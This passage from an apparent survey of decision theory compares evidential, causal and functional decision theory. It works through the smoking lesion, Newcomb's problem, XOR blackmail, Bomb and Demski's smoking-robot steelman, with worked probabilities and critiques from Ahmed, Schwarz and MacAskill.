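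Some evidentialists say the same about the smoking table. Suppose all 1,000 people follow EDT, have the same values as the agent, and cannot tell whether they have the lesion. If EDT recommends that one of them refrain, it recommends the same to all of them, and nobody smokes. The table includes 387 smokers, so it must describe people who decide in some other way. An agent who follows EDT should therefore not apply it to herself, but should compare herself with other people who follow EDT. If a few of them smoke by accident, and the accidents have nothing to do with the lesion, 30 percent of smokers and 30 percent of non-smokers have it. EDT then recommends smoking by a margin of 5. If everyone follows that recommendation, smoking is still not evidence of the lesion, so the recommendation still holds.

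This argument shows that a whole population cannot base a decision not to smoke on a correlation that its own behaviour would destroy. But it works only if the lesion does not affect people's values. If the lesion made some people love smoking enough to accept the risk, followers of EDT would divide into smokers and non-smokers, and the smokers would be more likely to have the lesion. The agent would then have to know how much she loves smoking, as the tickle defence requires.

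She must also know that she belongs to the group whose choices the lesion does not influence. Suppose she instead divides her credence between being an ordinary person, whose choices follow the original table, and being someone whose choice has nothing to do with the lesion. Thirty percent of people in each group have the lesion. The results depend partly on how often people in the uninfluenced group smoke.

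| Credence that she is ordinary | Share of the uninfluenced group who smoke | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she refrains | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.7% | 0.327 | 0.283 | Smoking |
| 0.2 | 38.7% | 0.353 | 0.266 | Refraining |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.423 | 0.289 | Refraining |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.312 | 0.203 | Refraining |

When both groups smoke equally often, EDT recommends refraining once she is more than about 15 percent confident that she is ordinary. When the groups smoke at different rates, her act is also evidence about which group she is in, and 10 percent confidence is enough. For example, if uninfluenced people rarely smoke, smoking suggests that she is ordinary, and ordinary smokers usually have the lesion.

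She could reply that, unlike ordinary smokers, she has just done an EDT calculation. But she can't infer from this whether the lesion affected her reasoning, since the lesion might make people more receptive to any argument for smoking. To use the reference-class argument, she thus needs to know how her decision came about rather than what she desires, and that may be no easier to find out.

### Why Ahmed takes one box

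Eells argued from self-knowledge for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Ahmed favours taking one. His first reason is that one-boxers gain more on average. Ahmed and Price (2011) defend this argument in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* against a baseball case in which Mary, an agent who follows EDT, keeps betting on the Red Sox and loses money. One of their objections is that it is strange for the predictor in that case to predict whether Mary will win her bets. Another is that EDT does worse only over a long run of bets.

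These objections may answer the baseball case, but they don't show that EDT always does better than CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse. He thinks such results prove little, because for almost any two theories someone can devise one case that favours the first and another that favours the second.

Ahmed's second reason is a case without a predictor. In Betting on the Past, Alice is highly confident that her choices are free but determined by the past. P is the claim that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

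| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Alice cannot affect the past, and Bet 1 is better by $9 whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, then the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, P is almost certainly true and she wins a dollar. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2, and Ahmed expects most people to agree. A causal theorist can reply, as Weirich notes, that someone who takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar would have lost ten with Bet 2. Two-boxers give the same reply when the predictor never errs, and anyone who accepted it there can accept it here. Still, recommending a bet the agent is almost certain to lose is uncomfortable when she could take one she is almost certain to win.

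Ahmed also attacks the principle behind the reply, that an act is irrational if the agent knows that some particular alternative would have left her better off. In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

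| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

However many boxes she took, an agent who follows CDT and trusts the predictor will bet that the prediction was right, and another sequence of choices would have earned her exactly $50 more. Ahmed argues that if the principle counts against one-boxers, it also counts against her.

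Weirich answers that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her, so a causal theorist can apply the principle to single choices and not to sequences. This distinction is reasonable, but Ahmed's argument is mainly defensive. He argues that an agent who follows EDT and bets on a correct prediction also passes up $50, and can do so consistently because she never accepted the principle.

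### Paying to see more red lights

If the best argument for EDT is that its followers do well, a case in which they pay and get nothing in return is a serious problem for the theory. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think they have found such a case. They grant that Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news, because other theories recommend taking one box for other reasons.

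In their example, kidnappers have captured John and tossed a fair coin. They will free him unharmed if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He first goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

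Paying cannot change the coin's result, so CDT and functional decision theory both recommend that John keep his dollar. An example with 200 prisoners like John, 100 for each result of the coin, shows why EDT recommends paying.

| | Red lights seen after tails | Red lights seen after heads | Share seen after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 0.900 |
| Everybody who sees red pays | 189 | 29 | 0.867 |

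Paying adds nine red lights to each group. There were few red lights after heads, so the extra ones make a red light slightly weaker evidence of torture. John's paying is evidence that he also pays in the other round, so if he pays, his credence that he faces torture is 0.867 instead of 0.9. Even if he has to pay twice, EDT recommends paying as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him, although the kidnappers torture 100 of the 200 prisoners whether or not the prisoners pay.

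EDT also recommends paying to avoid information in Newcomb's problem, but there the agent's ignorance changes what she will do later. John's only later decision that depends on the light is whether to waste another dollar. The argument from riches doesn't support EDT either, because people who pay are tortured as often as those who don't, and have less money.

Some evidentialists could avoid the problem by changing how John forms his credences. A minority view, the Relevance Limiting Thesis, implies that when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein rule out this response by adding a second coin, which makes one round's light bright and the other's dim. John then never has the same experience twice, so the thesis does not apply, and his credences in torture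 are again 0.867 and 0.9. For readers who think that memory loss is itself irrational, they replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

A ratifiability rule would probably change the verdict too. Once John has decided to pay, his credence in torture is 0.867 and he would rather keep the dollar, so paying is not ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein, whose argument is against EDT without additions, accept this but object that such rules sometimes forbid every option.

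They also say the tickle defence obviously fails, because the evidence comes from what John chooses and not from any desire that precedes the choice. This is clearly right if he is certain that his choices match. They add that the case still works if he is less than certain, which is more debatable. A follower of Eells could reply that if John fully knew his own beliefs and desires, he would already know how he is likely to act in the other round, and his present choice would add little evidence.

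Price's test may give evidentialists another reason to keep the dollar. If a random device assigned prisoners to pay or not to pay, the two groups would suffer torture equally often, so an evidentialist might conclude that paying is worthless. But John's credence, now that he sees red, depends on the share of red lights that follow tails, and under random assignment that share would still be 0.867 for payers and 0.9 for the rest. An evidentialist who wants to keep the dollar must explain why John should act on the rate per prisoner when his credence follows the rate per red light.

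In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) still holds that people should consider what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he reserves the ostrich comparison for theories that would recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes everything seem fine. They agree that EDT does not recommend the pill. But John's payment is foolish whether or not the ostrich comparison applies to it, and his case seems a stronger objection than the smoking lesion because he could know his desires perfectly and still face the same problem.

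### What EDT still has in its favour

EDT is harder to dismiss than this case suggests, because it scores each act by what the agent should expect if she does it. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem expects to take both boxes, and so is 99 percent sure that the opaque box is empty. CDT scores one-boxing at £10,000, although she believes that if she takes one box she will almost certainly leave with £1 million.

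Managing the news is harder than it sounds. A voter who fears that her candidate lost yesterday's election cannot raise her credence in victory by writing a false headline on the newspaper, because she knows she wrote it. EDT therefore gives her no reason to write it. EDT goes wrong only when an act really is evidence about something it cannot affect, and such cases are rarer than one would expect from the statistics.

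The philosopher Gary Drescher proposed imagining practice rounds of Newcomb's problem with play money. If the predictor is good enough, a player can choose for any reason at all, and the opaque box will be full whenever she takes only that box. The same exercise reveals a conflict in the smoking lesion problem. If a woman refrained from smoking in each of 1,000 practice lives, the original table implies that she would have the lesion in about 132 of them, but if 30 percent of people are born with it, she should have it in about 300. Either her choices control how often she is born with the lesion, in which case refraining is no longer silly, or the correlation disappears when she chooses freely. This is good support for treating the two problems differently, though it applies only to predictors who can foresee a player's whims.

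EDT's recommendation that John pay the dollar is hard to defend. So is its recommendation to pay in XOR Blackmail, where paying is good news about termites but has no effect on whether there are any. An agent who acts on desires she cannot identify may also still refrain from smoking when she should not.

Evidentialists could try to fix this last fault by having the agent take account of everything that influences her choice. But the more of these influences she accounts for, the closer EDT comes to CDT. She might then take both boxes, as Eells would, and might even refuse to cooperate with an identical copy of herself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Functional decision theory is meant to recommend taking one box, smoking, and keeping John's dollar, without requiring the agent to know what she wants.

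## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's decision procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) differs from EDT and CDT in what an agent supposes when she evaluates an option A. Under EDT, she supposes she has learned that she does A. Under CDT, she supposes that she does A while everything A cannot affect stays the same. Under FDT, she supposes that her decision procedure, which takes her from her credences and goals to a choice, outputs A wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

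Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. Neither affects the other, and their designs may differ, but their outputs are subjunctively dependent because they compute the same function. Causal dependence is a special case of this relation. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something different if the answer had been different. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one in Paris.

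People can stand in the same relation. Suppose Alice and Bob are psychological twins, who reason exactly alike, and they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can take $1,000 or leave it. If both follow CDT, they both take the $1,000 and get nothing more. If both follow FDT, each expects the other to reach the same conclusion, so they cooperate by leaving the money, and each receives $1 million.

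### The formula

Pearl's do-operator, which sets a variable and deletes the arrows into it, gives one version of CDT. FDT applies the same operator to a different variable:

CDT score of A = Σ P(S | do(act = A)) × U(A and S)

FDT score of A = Σ P(S | do(procedure outputs A)) × U(A and S)

The agent's diagram now needs a node for the output of her procedure, given her credences, utilities and the diagram itself. Arrows run from this node to her act and to whatever else depends on the same output. Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the difference in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as intervening on one's algorithm instead of one's action.

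In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor works from an accurate model of the agent, so one arrow runs from the node for her decision procedure to her act and another to the prediction. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing scores 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing scores 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. EDT gives the same two figures, although Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for one-boxing under EDT. The agent thinks it is a mistake to imagine her procedure producing a different choice while an accurate model of it still produces the old one. She does not believe that her choice sends a signal back in time.

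A lesion, by contrast, does not model the agent. No arrow runs from her decision procedure to the lesion or the cancer, so her chance of cancer is the same whichever output she supposes the procedure gives. She therefore smokes, as she would under CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining a follower of CDT who is offered two binding contracts. One commits her to taking one box and takes effect before the prediction. The other commits her to not smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would sign the first, because it makes the million much more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. The two problems therefore differ even by the standards of CDT. But a causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes, because the first contract works by causing a favourable prediction, and no contract can do that after the prediction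 has been made.

### Two utility functions

The smoking lesion problem needs more care because the lesion makes people love smoking, and what an agent loves is an input to her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give their agent, Fiona, one of two utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. As before, survival is worth $1,000,000, and cancer kills 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of the rest. Fiona cannot tell which utility function she has.

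There are then two procedures she might be running, one for each utility function, and she intervenes only on the one she is actually running. Suppose that she has the lesion. Let p be her credence that she has it, and q her credence that the other procedure would also output smoking. Her scores are:

Smoking: p × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

Refraining: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000q)

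The 10,000 comes from the 1 percent chance of surviving with the lesion, and the 990,000 from the 99 percent chance of surviving without it. The second term is the same in both lines because, if she does not have the lesion, the other procedure controls her act and the output she is considering makes no difference. Smoking therefore scores higher by p × $1,000. If p is 0.3 and q is 0, smoking scores $696,300 and not smoking scores $696,000. Under CDT the gap would be $1,000, because she would be choosing the act itself.

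If she does not have the lesion, the same calculation with the other utility function makes smoking worse by (1 − p) × $1, so she refrains, and the correct value of q is 0. Among people like Fiona, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, so smoking is perfect evidence of the lesion. Fiona still smokes if she has the lesion, since refraining would not remove it. The example also requires that she cannot see the result of her own calculation. A gain of $300 can come only from the first utility function and a loss of 70 cents only from the second, so she could tell from the result whether she has the lesion.

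Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on this success. They agree with Eells that it seems unrealistic for agents to be uncertain about their own desires, and they also argue that the problem is unfair to EDT, because the correlation would disappear if everyone followed EDT. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. (Abram Demski has designed a version with robots that is meant to escape the objection.) Yudkowsky and Soares instead offer two cases in which they think EDT fails for the same underlying reason.

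### The Cosmic Ray problem

An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a hospital check-up costing $1,000. Suppose she nearly always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her, ending up $900 worse off. Taking the $100 is then strong evidence that she has been struck, so EDT tells her to take the $1. Her belief in this correlation is accurate because she follows EDT. Under CDT or FDT, she would ignore the correlation and take the $100, and the correlation would disappear.

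It is hard to see how an agent would get into this position. If a ray strikes one time in a million, EDT favours the $1 only if taking $100 raises her credence in a ray by about 0.099, which requires her to be already about 99.9991 percent sure that she will decide on the $1. Someone who knows that she prefers more money and usually acts on her preferences would not start with that credence. Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen also applies here. If the ray acts after she has decided, her real option is to decide on the $100, which is not evidence of a ray. The problem remains only if the ray interferes with the decision itself and the agent already expects to choose badly. EDT does give such an agent bad advice, but self-knowledge largely prevents the problem.

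### XOR Blackmail

The second case, XOR blackmail, is more serious. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means exactly one of two.) She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

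If she pays, she can be sure that her house has no termites, so EDT scores paying at −$1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure that it has termites, so EDT scores refusing at −$1,000,000 and recommends paying. We can see the cost of this policy in a group of 1,000 homeowners, ten of whom have termites.

| | Letters | Houses with termites | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would pay | 990 | 10 | $10,990,000 |
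| Everyone would refuse | 10 | 10 | $10,000,000 |

People who would pay get the letter only when their houses have no termites, and they then pay the predictor $1,000. Termites are equally common in both rows. CDT recommends refusing because paying would not remove any termites. FDT also recommends refusing, but the agent imagines the alternative differently. Under both theories, a homeowner with termites thinks she would still have them if she had paid. Under CDT, she thinks she would also still have received the letter, so the predictor would have made a mistake. Under FDT, she thinks the predictor would not have sent the letter if her procedure had the output "pay".

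### Would self-knowledge help?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the tickle defence does not help here "in the slightest", since an agent who follows EDT pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge. This is correct for the problem as they state it. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is a common cause of two effects. Here, the termites and the agent's disposition start out unrelated, but both help determine whether the letter comes, so learning that it came creates a correlation between them. They also stipulate in a footnote that the predictor is infallible. So among people who receive the letter and share the same beliefs and desires, those who refuse have termites and those who pay do not. Knowing her own beliefs and desires cannot screen off the agent's act from the termites unless it makes her certain what she will do, in which case one of the two conditional probabilities is undefined.

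According to the footnote, it would be trivial to substitute a fallible predictor. But the substitution matters for the tickle defence. Suppose the predictor relies only on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are. If they incline her to refuse, she knows that he expected her to refuse, so the letter means that the house has termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to her loss. If they incline her to pay, the letter means that the house is sound, and she can keep her money. EDT recommends refusing in both cases, as Eells would want.

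But it takes very little to reverse this result. Suppose that she is inclined to refuse, that one house in 100 has termites, and that the predictor always detects her inclination but also foresees one in 100 of the occasions on which someone acts against it. If she refuses, she is still certain to have termites. If she pays, then either the predictor failed to foresee it and she has termites, or he did foresee it and she has none:

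P(termites | letter & pay) = (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5

Under EDT, the expected value of paying is then −$501,000 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000. Paying is worthwhile under EDT if it lowers the chance of termites by more than 0.001, so she would pay even if he foresaw only one such reversal in 90,000. The tickle defence therefore works only against a predictor who knows almost nothing about her choice that she does not know herself. The defence has the same weakness in Newcomb's problem, but many people are happy to take one box there, whereas few would want to defend paying for the letter.

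Yudkowsky and Soares also say that ratification does not help, but whether it does depends on how ratifiability is defined. Under Jeffrey's rule, paying is ratifiable, because someone who had decided to pay and then found herself refusing would conclude that the predictor had foreseen her refusal and that she had termites. Under Skyrms's stricter definition, refusing is ratifiable and paying is not. An agent who supposes that she pays becomes sure that the house is sound, and given that credence, she would prefer to keep the $1,000. But as before, Skyrms's definition depends on the causal judgements that Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

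### Which correlations count?

An agent can apply the FDT formula only if she knows where to draw the arrows in a diagram of subjunctive dependence. Pearl has a method for working out causal diagrams from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no equivalent for subjunctive dependence, and they describe this gap as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Some predictors succeed without modelling the agent's decision procedure. In an example from Levinstein and Soares, 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who follows FDT also takes both, because the prediction does not depend on her procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill bases an objection on a similar case, in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor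 knows only where the agent comes from. He thinks that most ways of predicting people work this way, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this result.

That seems the right reply for an agent who knows that she is Scottish. Her nationality then screens off her choice from the prediction, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The objection is stronger if she does not know what the predictor looked at. Her choice is then evidence about the money, and she has to decide whether it is the kind of evidence that FDT counts.

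MacAskill also argues that the line between a lesion and a predictor is arbitrary. Suppose that some bodily state makes people take one box and also, by a blind mechanism, puts money in that box. FDT treats the state like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now replace the mechanism with a person who examines the state, predicts the agent's choice, and puts in the money accordingly. FDT presumably now recommends taking one box. Between these cases are observers who only partly understand what they are doing, and somewhere among them a tiny change must reverse the recommendation. A defender can answer that every theory that compares scores has tipping points; CDT's recommendation, for example, flips when the agent's credence in some causal link passes a threshold. This answers the complaint about sharpness, but causal theorists have a much better account of causal links than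 anyone has of subjunctive dependence.

MacAskill's deeper worry is that nothing settles which function a physical object computes. A foreign calculator might show −7336 where an ordinary one shows 7336, and omit the minus sign where an ordinary one shows it. It computes a different function if its users read the sign in the usual way, but the same function if the sign marks positive numbers in their notation. MacAskill thinks that the choice between these readings is arbitrary, and that it is equally arbitrary whether a predictor's simulation counts as running the agent's procedure. People who think that minds are computations also need facts about what a physical system computes, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. This does not show that there are such facts, but it does mean that the problem is not unique to FDT.

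Even with a complete diagram, the agent has to suppose something impossible. A procedure that outputs one-boxing on certain inputs does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. So if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million. The paper replies that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This is a fair answer for an agent who does not yet know what her procedure will output, but Fiona is supposed to be nearly certain that she takes one box. Schwarz asks why she should not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two, which is false but possible, and the paper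 does not explain what would be lost by doing so.

### When the trait shapes the procedure

Fiona's lesion affected only her utility function. A hidden trait might also affect how an agent gets from her goals to a choice. Levinstein and Soares consider this in the Murder Lesion case, where 20 percent of people have a lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and certain to miss. They cannot draw an arrow from the lesion to FDT's output, because FDT is a fixed function and a lesion cannot change what it outputs for given inputs. The lesion must therefore affect whether the agent acts on that output.

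In their version, everyone is born with one of two programs. One shoots automatically in a fraction y of cases, the other holds fire automatically equally often, and in the remaining cases both do whatever FDT recommends. The lesion makes the first program more likely. FDT's output matters only in the remaining cases, among which the chance of the lesion is still 0.2, so shooting adds:

(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − y)

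FDT therefore recommends shooting. If y is 0.9, FDT controls one act in ten and shooting adds 0.2. Levinstein and Soares grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

This is a good answer if the agent can assume that FDT is producing her choice. But a lesion could instead bias her estimates, or make her stop deliberating as soon as she found a reason to shoot. She would then be following a slightly different procedure that seemed to her just like FDT. Concluding that she should shoot would be evidence of the lesion, and the figure of 0.2 would no longer be right for her. So FDT requires her to know which procedure is producing her choice, even though it doesn't require her to know what she wants. Huttegger's agents needed the same kind of knowledge to act with integrity.

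In the Psychopath Button, whether the agent should risk her life depends on this. Levinstein and Soares treat psychopathy as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways, which depend on the agent's procedure. If her procedure selected pressing, she would be a psychopath and would die, so she refrains. In a footnote they mention another reading, on which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning as the lesion does. On that reading, with the payoffs used earlier and a starting credence of 0.05 that she is a psychopath, pressing has an expected gain of 4.5 whenever FDT is in control, so she should press. She may be in no position to know which reading of psychopathy is correct.

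### Acting against what one can see

FDT also treats observations differently from EDT and CDT. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if her decision procedure took both boxes when she saw the million, the predictor would probably have left that box empty.

MacAskill gives an extreme example of this in a case he calls Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends taking the left box, since an agent whose procedure selects it nearly always finds no bomb there and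 saves $100. But this agent can see the bomb, and she knows that she will never face a predictor again. MacAskill holds that someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome, and he thinks no theory that violates this principle can be right.

Demski replies that the story includes other ways things could have gone, so we should score the agent's policy by the probabilities that held before the prediction. By that measure, taking the left box is clearly best. MacAskill objects that a woman who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that she prefers hummus, should not choose by her old expectations. This example fails because, even by her old expectations, her best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to like. Another reader notes that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent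 who sees one knows that the predictor has erred and can safely take the right box.

If the simulation did see a bomb, functional decision theory still recommends burning. Yudkowsky and Soares accept milder consequences of this kind. In their blackmail case, paying $1,000 would prevent a leak that costs the agent $1,000,000. The theory recommends refusing as long as the blackmailer's chance of wrongly expecting someone like her to pay is below 0.1 percent, even when she is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer has made that mistake. Schwarz calls such advice "insane", because she can no longer avoid the blackmail. Scoring policies in advance explains why she would have wanted to be someone who refuses, but it does not obviously give her a reason to refuse now.

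### Who does better?

The main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more of what they want. Schwarz agrees that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, since blackmailers tend to leave them alone. But among people who face the same choice, such as whether to pay a blackmailer who has already made a threat, followers of CDT do better. He also describes a case where he sees no advantage for FDT on any measure. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He values even a miserable existence, so FDT recommends that he have children, and he is miserable.

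Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, though they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness. The restriction answers some objections. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026), imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, and a reader responds that one can invent such a government for any theory. But Schwarz notes that causal theorists do not consider Newcomb's problem fair either, because the agent's winnings depend on what is already in the box. Without an independent test of fairness, the claim that FDT wins all fair problems comes close to assuming that FDT is right.

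Both critics think CDT can explain FDT's appeal. MacAskill separates the question of which act is rational from that of what sort of person to be, and suggests applying CDT to both. Defecting may then be the rational act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though it is better to be someone who cooperates. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about others and is too proud to submit to blackmail. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the two sides as deadlocked over their intuitions and proposes reading FDT as a theory of commitment. On such a reading, FDT would conflict much less with CDT and would no longer be a rival to it.

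### Is the agent an algorithm?

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, objects to how people argue for FDT. He shares the intuitions that one should smoke in the lesion case and cooperate with one's twin, but thinks that an intuition about what to do is only a clue to the reasons for doing it. The reason for smoking seems to be that decisions are not about managing the news. But the reason for cooperating seems to be that the twin is logically guaranteed to do the same, and relying on that guarantee looks very much like managing the news. FDT removes this conflict by identifying the agent with her algorithm, which the twin also runs, so that she controls both choices. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be a human being, not an algorithm. There may be good independent arguments for identifying agents with their algorithms, but he thinks that Levinstein and Soares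 do so mainly because it gives the verdicts they want.

This criticism would also count against much of the work on CDT and EDT, since Egan and Wedgwood both start from verdicts about cases. It seems more damaging to FDT because the theory's advice depends so heavily on what the agent takes herself to be. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one argument that does not rest on verdicts. In a deterministic world, a follower of CDT can physically perform only one act, yet she deliberates by imagining that she performs others. If she may do that, they argue, a follower of FDT may imagine a different output from a function that can have only one. This shows that both theories make agents imagine impossibilities, but not that a person controls every system that computes what she computes. It is easier to accept that a computer program has this control, since its copies run the same code, and Yudkowsky and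 Soares expect AI systems to face problems with copies and predictors often.

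## Agents that cannot observe their own preferences

It is hard to imagine a person who cannot tell whether she wants to smoke, and this has helped defenders of EDT. A machine with the same ignorance is easier to imagine, because an engineer could simply leave out the connection between the part that stores its goals and the part that stores its beliefs. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) rebuilds the smoking lesion problem around such machines. (To steelman an argument is to put it in its strongest form.)

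Demski wanted a good reason to prefer CDT to EDT, and thought most of the usual ones were poor. He counts Newcomb's problem against CDT. He considers the standard smoking lesion problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, whereas followers of EDT would not smoke. EDT gives bad advice in XOR blackmail, but an agent could use EDT only once, when it is created, to choose a policy for its whole life. Before any letter arrives, refusing to pay is the cheaper policy. Demski calls this "updateless" EDT, and he wanted a case that it would also get wrong.

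### The smoking robots

Each robot has an epistemic module and a decision module. The epistemic module holds the robot's credences about the world, along with its causal beliefs if it follows CDT. The decision module combines these with the robot's utility function, scores each act and picks the best. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function or to the workings of the decision module, so the robot has neither a tickle nor a metatickle to notice. It chooses in line with its preferences but can learn what they are only from its acts.

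A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot, smoke-lovers and others. Smoking is worth +10 to smoke-lovers and −1 to the others, who would pay for something they do not enjoy. Being destroyed is worth −100 to any robot. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. The robots know all this, but they have not seen the list and do not know which type they are.

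| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Refrains, destroyed | Refrains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

No lover ever survives. But a lover's epistemic module gives survival some credence, so its decision module has to score that outcome too.

Under CDT, the lover holds its chance of destruction fixed, and smoking scores 10 higher whatever that chance is. All lovers smoke and the others refrain. Under EDT, a lover's scores are:

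V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(lover | smoke)

V(refrain) = −100 × P(lover | refrain)

The two acts tie when smoking raises the robot's credence that it is a lover by exactly 0.1. The probabilities depend on how often each type smokes, which depends on the scores. If robots of both types smoked only by rare accident, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, and lovers would start to smoke. If every lover smoked and the others did not, smoking would make destruction look nearly certain, and lovers would stop. Lovers therefore settle at the smoking rate that makes the two acts tie. Demski supposes that a little noise in the calculations decides what each robot does when the scores are this close.

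A reader worked out the rate in the comments on the post and confirmed it with a simulation. Let n be the share of lovers, e the small rate at which the other robots smoke by accident, and k × e the rate at which lovers smoke. Since almost nobody smokes, the share of lovers among those who refrain stays close to n. The scores therefore tie when

kn / (kn + 1 − n) − n = 0.1

and solving for k gives

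k = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

With n = 0.5, k is 1.5, so lovers smoke only 1.5 times as often as robots that smoke by accident. The formula holds for n below 0.9. Above that, even learning for certain that it was a lover would raise a robot's chance of destruction by less than 0.1, too little to deter it from smoking. Lovers then smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which is often enough that refraining becomes reassuring evidence that a robot is not a lover.

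| Share of lovers | How often lovers smoke | P(destroyed if it smokes) | P(destroyed if it refrains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25e | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5e | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.25e | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Suppose the factory makes 100,000 robots, half of them lovers, and e is one in a thousand. If the robots follow EDT, 75 lovers and 50 others smoke. The remaining 49,925 lovers each give up a pleasure worth 10, and the hunter destroys all 50,000 lovers anyway.

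According to the reference-class argument, a follower of EDT may ignore the population figures because they describe people who decide differently. The robot case answers this argument. Every robot follows EDT and knows that the others do too, yet smoking is still evidence of a robot's type because the two types have different goals. Functional decision theory avoids EDT's mistake here, as it did in the case where Fiona did not know which of two utility functions she had.

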